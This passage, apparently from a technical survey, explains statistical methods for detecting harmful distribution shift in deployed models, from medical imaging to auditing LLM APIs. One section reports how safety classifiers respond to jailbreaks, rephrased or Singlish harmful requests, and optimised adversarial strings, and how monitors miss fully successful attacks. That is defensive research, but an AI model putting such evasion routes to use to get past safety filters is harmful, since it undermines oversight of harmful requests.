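| 4 | 70% to 30% | 0.38 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 25% to 75% | 0.34 | 12.7% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 25% to 40% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 25% to 10% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 8.7% |

The shift with the largest distance in the table raises the error by less than one percentage point, because the classes hardly overlap and the classifier handles both well. The last two rows have the same distance, but the error rises by four points in one and falls by four in the other. Class 1 is harder for this classifier, so the error falls when that class becomes rarer.

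A distance can still put an upper bound on the harm if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The classifier then has a fixed error probability at each input, so with a total variation distance of 0.1, its error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

The KS distance between the classifier's confidence distributions before and after the shift gives a similar bound. Suppose the error probability decreases from 50% at the lowest confidence to 0% at the highest, and the shift leaves this relation unchanged. A decreasing function is a weighted sum of step functions, and the shift can change the average of each step function by at most the KS distance. The error rate can therefore rise by at most 0.5 times the KS distance, or five percentage points for a distance of 0.1.

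This bound needs a large batch to be useful. For a batch of 50, the true KS distance may exceed the observed one by up to about 0.19 at 95% confidence, so the error could have risen by nearly 10 points even if the observed distance were zero. Limiting the possible rise to five points would take at least 185 inputs. A small batch that raises no alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model still works. If the relation between confidence and error has also changed, the bound does not hold, whatever the batch size.

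### Harm in rare groups

A shift can also do serious harm while barely increasing any of the distances. Suppose 2% of patients have a certain implant, and a software update on the scanner raises the model's error rate for them from 10% to 60%. By the rule for mixed batches, a batch test would need about 2,500 times as many inputs as if every patient had the implant. Measuring overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because the overall error rises by one percentage point, well within a five-point tolerance.

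The operator could find it quickly by looking at these patients separately. If the earlier error rate of 10% is well established, an alarm that goes off at three or more errors in six labelled patients has a false alarm rate of 1.6% and a power of 82%. About 300 patients must be scanned to find six with the implant.

This works only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* that hospitals often have not measured the attributes that matter, or do not know which ones they are. The paper therefore tests the images themselves. The tests are meant to detect a change in how common each group is, such as when a hospital with poor cameras becomes the main user of a model validated at many sites.

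Koch and colleagues compare a classifier test, an MMD test with a learned kernel, and KS tests on the outputs of the monitored model. None of these tests needs labels for the deployed images. The classifier and the learned kernel need deployed images for training as well as testing. The KS tests need them only for testing, so they are easier to use with a small batch. Koch and colleagues train the kernel to maximise the MMD alone, because the usual adjustment for its variability did not help in their earlier work.

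A shift that does no measurable harm can still matter for a medical device. Regulators approve a device based on its performance in a validation study, and the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring it afterwards. If the patients differ from those in the study, the reported performance no longer describes the device in use, even if its actual performance has not fallen. An alarm about such a shift is useful to the manufacturer because it shows that the validation needs checking, though it does not show that the model should be withdrawn or retrained.

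### Tracking the error with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas measure the harm directly, using correct labels for some of the deployed inputs. The operator chooses a loss, which scores each prediction, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk is the average loss. Before deployment, the operator computes an upper confidence bound U on the risk from labelled reference data. During operation, each new label updates a lower confidence bound L_t on the current risk, and the monitor raises an alarm when

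L_t > U + tolerance.

The lower bounds must all hold simultaneously, because the operator checks them after every label. Betting tests like those in the previous section are one way to construct them. If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the sequence L_t has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm for a harmless shift counts as false here, so the guarantee also limits these alarms, which a two-sample test does not prevent.

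The guarantee requires independent inputs and a bounded loss. If the loss were unbounded, a huge loss too rare to appear in the sample could account for most of the risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas make no assumption about the type of shift, so the method also works when the relation between inputs and labels changes. But the labelled inputs must be representative of all deployed inputs. If radiologists label only the cases that look doubtful, the monitor will overestimate the error.

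Labels that arrive late leave the guarantee intact but delay the alarm.

Confirming harm can take far more data than detecting a shift. In the simulated example where class 1 grows from 25% to 75%, the mean of the main feature moves by 0.76 standard deviations, and detecting this with 80% power takes about 11 unlabelled inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled reference points, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of five points, an alarm then requires evidence that the error exceeds about 20%. Because the true error is 26%, getting that evidence with 80% power takes about 450 labels in a single test at a fixed time, and somewhat more with continuous monitoring.

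The reference data also limit what the monitor can detect. In this example, a rise of six points is above the tolerance but below the 7.5 points required for an alarm. More deployed labels would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the reference set. Reducing the margin from 2.5 points to about one would require roughly six times as many labelled reference inputs.

### A running average reacts slowly

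When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the running risk, the average error since monitoring began. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas start with 25% of points in class 1 and raise the share by 10 percentage points after every 200 inputs, up to 85%. The current error exceeds the tolerance of five points as soon as the share reaches 45%, after 400 inputs. The running risk exceeds it only after about 945 inputs, because the average still includes the earlier, easier ones. Their test consistently detected the rise, but even with the exact error probabilities, a monitor of the running risk could not have detected it until those 545 additional inputs had arrived.

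The delay is longer when a model has worked well for a long time. If the error jumps from 12.7% to 26% after 10,000 good inputs, about 6,000 inputs from after the jump must arrive before the running risk rises by five percentage points. To avoid this, the operator can start a new test at every input and raise an alarm as soon as any test detects a rise. As with e-detectors, the guarantee is then a minimum average time between false alarms. With independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm limit, that minimum would be only 20 inputs, so each test needs a much stricter limit.

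The method separated harmless from harmful changes in two image experiments. In the first, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean MNIST digits, then gave it blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn across them, and digits moved within the frame. They set the tolerance at 10 percentage points and ran each case 50 times, in batches of 50. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it arguably looks like the mildest of the three changes.

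The second experiment used a model that gives each CIFAR-10 image a set of possible labels designed to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of fog, and only the thickest consistently reduced this coverage by more than the five-point tolerance. Fog did less harm when they made the sets larger. Whether a shift is harmful can therefore depend on how the operator uses the model's output.

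Even with labels, a monitor that tests for any change can fail to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran a conformal martingale, the betting test based on ranks, with a score that fell when the classifier gave the correct label a low rank. The test behaved similarly when the share of class 1 drifted from 10% to 45%, which was mostly harmless, and when it drifted from 50% to 85%, which was harmful throughout. It missed the harmful shift when that shift was present from the start, because the distribution did not change during monitoring. The risk monitor can detect such a shift because it compares performance with a fixed standard.

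### A few labels and many predictions

Labels are usually scarce while unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to predict the missing labels and correct its mistakes with the few true labels available. At each step they estimate the risk as

R = A + η(B − C).

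Here A is the average loss on the labelled inputs against their true labels, B is the average loss on the unlabelled inputs against their predicted labels, and C is the average loss on the labelled inputs against their predicted labels. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

As before, the labelled inputs must be a random sample of the deployed ones. B and C then have the same expected value, because they differ only in which inputs they average over. The correction therefore averages to zero, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the predicted labels are. The correction helps when the labelled inputs happen to be unusually easy, because C then tends to be lower than B and the correction raises the estimate.

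The gain depends on how closely the predicted losses follow the true ones. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, equal error rates and the best choice of η, the variance of the estimate is

1 − 0.94ρ²

times the variance with labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the true loss and the predicted loss on the same input. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 40%, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 77%. The estimate can also range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and confidence bounds for a wider range are less tight. If the predictions are poor, this penalty can outweigh the gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η using the data from the previous 60 steps. With an inaccurate second model, the adjusted version did about as well as labels alone, while a fixed η could do worse.

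Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, this one guarantees a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and it requires no assumption about the second model's accuracy. The experiments generally set this limit at 25%, much looser than the 5% common elsewhere. In a separate check on a language model without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

In the main image experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and a deeper network predicted the labels. The true risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using labels alone did so at about step 800. A method without labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment. The combined method's delay was therefore a fifth shorter than with labels alone, but it had used about 760 labels and 11,400 unlabelled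 images by the time it raised the alarm.

The deployed model can also serve as its own second model, but a loss that only counts errors would then always be zero, because the model's prediction is compared with itself. Zhang and colleagues instead used the squared difference between the model's probabilities and its predicted label, which is larger when the model is less confident. The alarm then came at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone.

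They also monitored a small language model answering multiple-choice and similar questions, which became harder from step 200. The risk crossed the tolerance at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the combined method and about step 530 with labels alone. Better predicted labels gave earlier alarms, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

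These savings are modest for an operator who already has one label per step. The method seems most attractive where labels arrive automatically. Zhang and colleagues simulated a radio receiver that got one known test symbol and 32 unknown ones in each block of data, so it could check its decoding without manual labelling.

### Disagreement without labels

Some operators have no labels at all when they need to decide. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which checks whether plausible alternatives to the deployed model disagree with it more often than usual. Detectron trains such alternatives on every batch, but D3M draws them from a distribution that the model learns once:

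1. Train the classifier with a final layer that gives a normal distribution of scores for each class instead of a single score. The average prediction serves as the deployed model.
2. Take a batch of unshifted inputs that played no part in training. Draw 5,000 sets of alternative predictions for it, find the share of inputs on which each set disagrees with the deployed model, and keep the highest share.
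3. Repeat the second step for 1,000 unshifted batches to find the normal range of this maximum.
4. Compute the same maximum for the deployed batch and raise an alarm if it is above the chosen quantile, such as the 90th percentile for a false alarm rate of 10%.

Once the model is in use, D3M needs no training data or further training. This suits hospitals that are not allowed to keep patient records on the device. However, D3M requires the classifier to have the special final layer.

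The result depends mainly on how uncertain the model is. The procedure draws each input's alternative label separately, so the number of disagreements depends on how likely each input is to produce one. In a batch of 10 inputs that each have a 10% chance of disagreement, the highest of the 5,000 disagreement shares is usually 50% or 60%. With a 20% chance each, it is usually 70% or 80%. D3M would therefore respond to a shift that makes the model less certain even if its answers remain correct, and it could miss confident errors.

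Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of their method. It searches all classifiers that are about as accurate as the deployed one on reference data for the one that disagrees with it most on the batch. They assume two classes, independent inputs and an unchanged relation between inputs and labels. They define a shift as deteriorating if some equally accurate classifier disagrees with the deployed model more often than before the shift.

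If the set of classifiers contains the true labelling rule, that rule is one of the alternatives, so this definition covers every shift that raises the error. It also covers shifts towards inputs on which the alternatives are wrong and the deployed model is right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which deterioration and a rise in error coincide, but no shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and ε is a small error rate. Disagreement is an event, and an event's probability cannot change by more than the total variation distance, so the rise is at most κ.

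For shifts that are not deteriorating in this sense, the idealised test keeps the false alarm rate close to the chosen level α. The excess over α is proportional to exp(−nε₀² + d), where n is the number of training inputs, ε₀ is a margin on the error rate and d measures the flexibility of the classifiers. This excess can be tiny for simple models, but for a neural network with d equal to a million and a margin of 0.05, it becomes small only when n exceeds about 400 million. The idealised test can also miss a real deterioration, however large the batch, if the alternatives disagree with the deployed model at least as much on reference data as on deployment data. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

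Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the three shifts used for Detectron, all of which lower performance. The table shows the average detection rates.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

D3M's rates look close to Detectron's, but its intended false alarm rate was 10%, while the figures that Nguyen and colleagues give for Detectron and the other tests are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for 5%. D3M was also unstable with small batches. On the heart disease records with 50 inputs, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points, so the same procedure could give one hospital a sensitive monitor and another a nearly useless one.

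Two further choices probably make the results look better than an operator should expect. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs whose false alarm rate on separate unshifted data was below 10%, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator could do the same check before deployment but would need more reference data. They also chose the method's settings partly by how well it detected the shifted data, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

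The more relevant evidence on harmless shift comes from the records of over 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on later half-years up to 2021, and D3M, with an intended false alarm rate of 5% and batches of 200, raised few alarms compared with the other tests. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Performance fell clearly and all the tests detected the change. Together, these results support the claim that D3M raises no alarm on some harmless shifts that other tests report. A shift that does only moderate harm would be a harder test, and the age experiment provides little evidence about that case because its two patient groups differ so much.

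### From an alarm to a decision

Even with labels, the answer depends on how the operator measures performance, because an average can stay nearly level while some patients are harmed. In the study of chest X-rays during COVID-19, Kore and colleagues averaged the AUROC over 14 findings, so a fall of 0.14 for one finding would lower the average by only 0.01. The AUROC would not change at all if the model's outputs for a finding all rose by the same amount, but a fixed threshold would then flag more of the healthy patients for follow-up.

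Badea and colleagues ask what an operator should conclude when a test on image features and a test on the model's outputs disagree. They note that, under current guidance for health care, every monitor should be linked to a planned response. An operator might check the scanner if only the image features change, but review recent diagnoses if the outputs change.

If a hospital uses a batch test to decide when to collect labels, the number it collects depends on the test's false alarm rate. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate gives 2.6 false alarms a year on average. If each leads the hospital to collect the 450 labels needed in the simulated example, it collects about 1,170 labels a year even when nothing changes. Labelling one random case a day requires only 365 labels a year, but collecting 450 would take 15 months, and harm could continue all that time. The batch test makes more sense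 where harm must be detected quickly and the hospital can label many stored cases at once.

Even if the labels show that a shift is harmless, the next batch will trigger the alarm again, because the inputs still differ from the old reference data. The hospital can add the newly labelled cases to the reference set, since it has validated the model on them. But with 450 labels, the 95% confidence interval for an error rate of 13% extends about three percentage points either way, so repeated updates could let the error rate rise in steps too small to confirm. The hospital should therefore keep comparing the error rate with the one from the original validation.

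## Monitoring language models and their safety filters

Let π(x) be the distribution of users' prompts x, and P(y|x) the distribution of a language model's responses y to a given prompt. A batch of incoming prompts can reveal a change in π. An operator or an outside auditor can test for a change in the model itself by sending the same prompts again and checking whether P(y|x) has changed. The responses in ordinary traffic follow the sum of π(x)P(y|x) over all prompts, so their distribution can change for either reason. If a chatbot's answers get longer, users may be asking for more essays, or the developer may have updated the model.

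Most tests on prompts first turn the text into numbers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses the language model's own hidden states, the values its layers compute while processing a prompt, and averages them over the prompt's tokens, which are words or parts of words. With this method, the operator doesn't need a separate embedding model. However, updating the language model changes its hidden states, so the operator must then process the reference prompts again. Otherwise, the test could raise an alarm because the model changed, not the prompts.

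### Dependent traffic and moving baselines

A permutation test assumes that, without a shift, the order of the inputs carries no information. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) explains that this assumption is hard to justify for a deployed language model because users write their next prompt in response to the last answer, and the system may add earlier messages, retrieved documents or output from software tools. Xie suggests reducing each completed interaction to a score, such as whether the user corrected the answer, and monitoring how that score behaves given the interactions before it.

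Like video frames, dependent prompts carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If 10 users send 10 prompts each, and a feature has a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same user, the 100 prompts carry about as much information about the feature's mean as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent prompts. A permutation test should therefore keep each user's prompts together when it reshuffles the data.

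The mix of prompts also varies with the time of day. If coding questions make up 50% of prompts in office hours and 20% at night, they might make up 35% of a reference set drawn from the whole day. A test on this share needs only about 60 independent prompts to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so a busy service would get alarms every day and every night. Comparing each batch with the same hours in earlier weeks would avoid these alarms.

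A fixed reference set becomes outdated as users and tools change, and Xie cites work on multi-agent AI systems, where fixed baselines may be inadequate. A moving reference, such as last week's traffic, adapts to gradual changes but can hide them. If the share of one kind of prompt grows by one percentage point a week, it is 30 points higher after 30 weeks, but each week differs from the last by only one point. Detecting a one-point change takes roughly 900 times as many prompts as detecting a 30-point change. An operator can keep both a recent reference set and the original one.

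### Monitoring the scores of a safety classifier

A safety classifier scores the probability that a prompt is harmful, and a service can use the score to decide whether to block the prompt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether these scores reveal a change in the prompts. It used two small networks, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters and ShieldGemma with 9 billion.

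Each trial used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source. The monitor computed the KS distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and a reference set of the same size, taken from the start of the stream. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest distance in each and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. The threshold therefore allows for the overlap between successive windows of scores.

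The new prompts were mostly harmful requests, and Leong used five sets of prompts. The first four were requests rephrased by a language model, requests in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), requests inside long harmless texts, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from public collections. In the fifth, each harmful request ended in a string that an algorithm had optimised to mislead a classifier. The table shows the average number of new prompts before the monitor raised an alarm, and how often it did so on a separate stream of 500 harmless prompts.

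| Classifier | Rephrased | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Optimised strings | False alarms per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 trials, but in 68 of them the alarm came before the new prompts began. In 45 trials the monitor also raised an alarm on the paired harmless stream, and seven trials had both faults. Leong counts the other 694 trials (86.8%) as valid detections. Their average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

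The rule for mixed batches explains much of this delay. When k of the latest 100 prompts come from the new source, the true KS distance is at most k/100. In one experiment with DeBERTa and a window of 100, the threshold was 0.29, so an alarm requires about 29 new prompts even if the classifier separates the two sources perfectly. The large classifiers probably took longer because their scores for harmless and harmful prompts overlap more.

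These delays apply to an extreme shift, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The better a classifier recognises harmful prompts, the more its scores rise and the sooner the alarm comes, so the delays do not show that the monitor can detect a failing classifier. Some of the test material was also flawed. The software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from 200 of the 300 long texts, and 14% to 20% of the rephrased prompts were refusals by the language model meant to rephrase them.

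The false alarm rates are for streams of 500 harmless prompts. Over 20 such streams, or 10,000 prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 33% at the lowest rate in the table and 86% at the highest, if the streams were independent. Leong also warns that the streams used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to check them.

### Mixed and varied traffic

When only 30% of the new prompts were harmful, the KS distance could hardly exceed the threshold of 0.29, and the monitor detected 4 of 10 shifts. Increasing the reference set from 100 to 500 scores lowered the threshold to 0.19, and the monitor then detected all 10. An earlier version of the study had claimed that a betting test was better at detecting such weak shifts, but Leong withdrew the claim after finding that the test had done better only because it had more reference data.

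In a simulation, CUSUM was better than the KS monitor at detecting a small but persistent share of harmful prompts. The KS monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only when 20% of prompts were harmful, whereas CUSUM did so at 4%. At 4%, CUSUM's average detection delay was about 930 prompts, of which about 37 would be harmful.

This advantage may not carry over to real traffic, where harmless prompts vary more. Leong combined general questions with code, creative writing and longer conversations, and removed any prompts that DeBERTa scored as harmful. The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and setting a new threshold on the varied prompts reduced it to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

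Monitoring the scores also fails when an attack succeeds completely, because the harmful prompts then score like harmless ones. Leong collected 22 prompts containing optimised strings that had misled DeBERTa. The monitor detected them in 2 of 40 trials using DeBERTa's scores and in 14 of 40 using Llama Guard's. Comparing the two classifiers' scores on each prompt and flagging unusually large disagreements worked better. This method flagged 37 of a larger set of 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack.

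In a smaller experiment, an MMD test on the classifiers' embeddings detected all 120 shifts, using batches of 100 prompts, all of them new. It raised false alarms on 0% to 10% of unshifted batches, depending on the classifier, but these rates are rough because they come from only 30 batches per classifier. The test may need far fewer than 100 prompts to detect shifts this large, but Leong did not try smaller batches.

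### Recalibration after an alarm

Leong also tried to make the classifiers reliable again after an alarm without collecting new labels. Each classifier returns a set of possible labels, which should contain the correct one 90% of the time, and 300 labelled prompts determine how large the sets must be. After an alarm, a logistic regression learns to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, so that the labelled prompts most similar to the new traffic can be given more weight.

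This recalibration failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Their embeddings contain 768 to 4,096 numbers, enough for the regression to separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. Every labelled prompt therefore received the lowest permitted weight, and the method could not favour those most like the new traffic. After the switch to rephrased harmful prompts, coverage (the share of prompts whose set contains the correct label) fell by 52 to 73 percentage points for these classifiers, and recalibration restored less than two points. For DeBERTa, recalibration raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

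Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers improved coverage on the jailbreak collection from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the method failed again for both models.

Even the successful cases are weak evidence. All the labelled prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so reweighting the labelled prompts could not directly show how the classifier errs on harmful ones. A prediction set containing both labels is also always correct, and Leong did not measure how often the method returned one. DeBERTa's coverage rose from 91% before the shift to 98.5% on the jailbreaks, which may mean that many sets contained both labels and so were not useful.

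### A test for samples of unequal size

A monitor can also compare a response with its prompt. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) does this to detect hallucinations, statements that the source text in the prompt does not support. It uses the hidden states of the prompt's tokens as the reference data and those of the response's tokens as the batch. The two samples can differ greatly in size, as when an operator compares a small batch with a large reference set.

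ASK-NN pools the two samples, finds the k nearest neighbours of each reference point, and counts how many of them are also reference points. With n₁ reference points and n points in total, the expected count without a shift is

k n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1).

If the batch moves away from the reference data, fewer reference points have neighbours in the batch and the count rises. With k = 1, this signal is too weak for very small batches. Even without any shift, in a batch of two points with many features, there is about a 13% chance that neither point is the nearest neighbour of any reference point. So a test at the 5% level can never raise an alarm, however far the batch has moved. A larger k reduces this problem.

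In simulations with 250 points in each sample, ASK-NN was the best of the tests when the batch had the same mean as the reference data but a wider spread. ASK-NN counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. With many features, this kind of shift raises the count from the expected 125 to about 250, because reference points lie closer to the centre and nearly every point has one as its nearest neighbour. An older, symmetric test also counts the batch points whose nearest neighbour is in the batch, and this number falls to about zero. The test's total therefore stays at about 250, almost exactly the value expected without a shift, and it had almost no power in the simulations.

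ASK-NN would probably miss a batch that is less spread out than the reference data. Most nearest neighbours would then lie in the batch, which lowers the count, and the test raises an alarm only when the count is high. A language model that began to give more repetitive answers could cause such a shift. Zakharov and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any difference as both samples grow, but this does not help with a small batch, and they simulated only wider spreads.

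On real text, the derived threshold formula gave unreliable false alarm rates, which a permutation test corrected. In detecting hallucinations, ASK-NN reached AUROCs of 54% to 78% across three datasets and two language models, compared with 53% to 73% for the MMD. ASK-NN was never more than three percentage points better than the symmetric test. All the simulations used samples of equal size, so they do not show whether ASK-NN has an advantage when the sizes are very unequal.

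### Whether a service still runs the same model

Many developers use language models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider's computers. The provider may change the model without telling them, for example by quantising it (storing its weights less precisely) to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the MMD to compare a service's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model. Its kernel compares only responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. A kernel that looks for identical responses could in principle detect any difference, but a small sample rarely contains two identical responses.

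With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models, at a 5% false alarm rate. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a model's output.) Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and found that responses from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Such a difference is not necessarily harmful, since the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on a coding test.

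If the auditor can run a trusted copy of the model, a single response per prompt from the service may be enough. In the test described in *DiFR* (2025), the auditor uses the trusted copy to draw about 100 responses to each prompt and to rank the service's response among them by probability. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts are evenly spread.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, avoid comparing whole responses. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test works as follows:

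1. Send the single letter "x" as a prompt, ask for one token of output, and record the 5 to 20 log probabilities that come back.
2. Repeat the request, because the values fluctuate slightly with the provider's hardware and other users' requests.
3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier requests and over the later ones.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
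5. Use a permutation test to check whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

With 10 requests to each model, this test separated original models from slightly altered ones with an average AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 67% for the MMD test on the same alterations. Chauvin and colleagues report that it can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights once using one conversation. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the weights far less, was harder to detect. The test also reached an AUROC of 90% when about one weight in a thousand had been set to zero, while the MMD test reached that level only when half of them had been.

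The researchers estimate that hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year, but this covers one request an hour, so collecting 10 new responses takes 10 hours. Collecting 10 responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. The main limitation is access, because only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a common gateway, returned log probabilities.

The researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months, comparing the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. This made about 375,000 overlapping comparisons, so a 5% test would have raised thousands of false alarms. They instead required the distance between the two sets of responses to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. This revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed any of them. Of the four providers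 contacted, two did not reply and two would not share details. One of the 37 was probably only a change in how the service displayed tokens. Because the comparison always used the previous day's responses, it could also have missed a gradual change.

### Why chosen prompts need fewer samples

An auditor can choose prompts that are unusually sensitive to a change in the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts at which two first tokens are tied for most likely. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model's internal scores for two leading tokens differ by Δ, the leading one has probability

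1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T))

at temperature T, ignoring all other tokens. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time. If a small alteration to the model then moves Δ from 0 to 0.02, the probability rises only to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at a temperature of 0.01. If Δ was already 1, the same alteration makes no visible difference at the low temperature, because the model always chooses the same token. Most ordinary prompts are probably of this second kind.

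The method sends five such prompts three times each and compares the first tokens with 50 stored responses per prompt. These 15 requests can be enough to detect a change, for example with a simple rule that reports one when the three responses to each prompt all begin with the same token. If two tokens are exactly tied on every prompt, the three responses to a prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the rule gives a false alarm in only one of 1,024 tests on average. If a change to the model breaks all five ties, so that each prompt always gets the same first token, the rule detects it every time.

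In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used a more flexible measure, the average total variation distance, and detected small alterations with an AUROC of 90%. A year of hourly tests would cost about $2.20, and the tests need only the service's ordinary output. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for just over three quarters of 131 services. They monitored 53 services from an earlier selection for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched the provider's public record of replacing the model.

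Repeating the same prompts also removes the variation between prompts. Suppose an operator scores each response in ordinary traffic, and 90% of the variance in the scores comes from differences between prompts. The operator needs about 620 responses to detect a model change that raises the mean score by 0.1 standard deviations (n ≈ 6.2/δ²). An auditor who already knows the average score for each test prompt can subtract it, which leaves 10% of the variance, and so needs only about 62 responses. Choosing sensitive prompts reduces the number further. A monitor of incoming prompts has neither advantage, because users choose the prompts and the monitor measures the variation between them.

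Chosen prompts can still miss a fault that affects only part of a service. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse. Nobody detected them for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. If a test request has the same 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, the rule for mixed batches implies that the auditor needs about 39 times as many requests as if every request reached one. If the fault affects only long prompts, sending the letter "x" will never reveal it. Ordinary traffic includes long prompts, but an operator who monitors it must work out whether a shift comes from the model or only from a change in what users ask.
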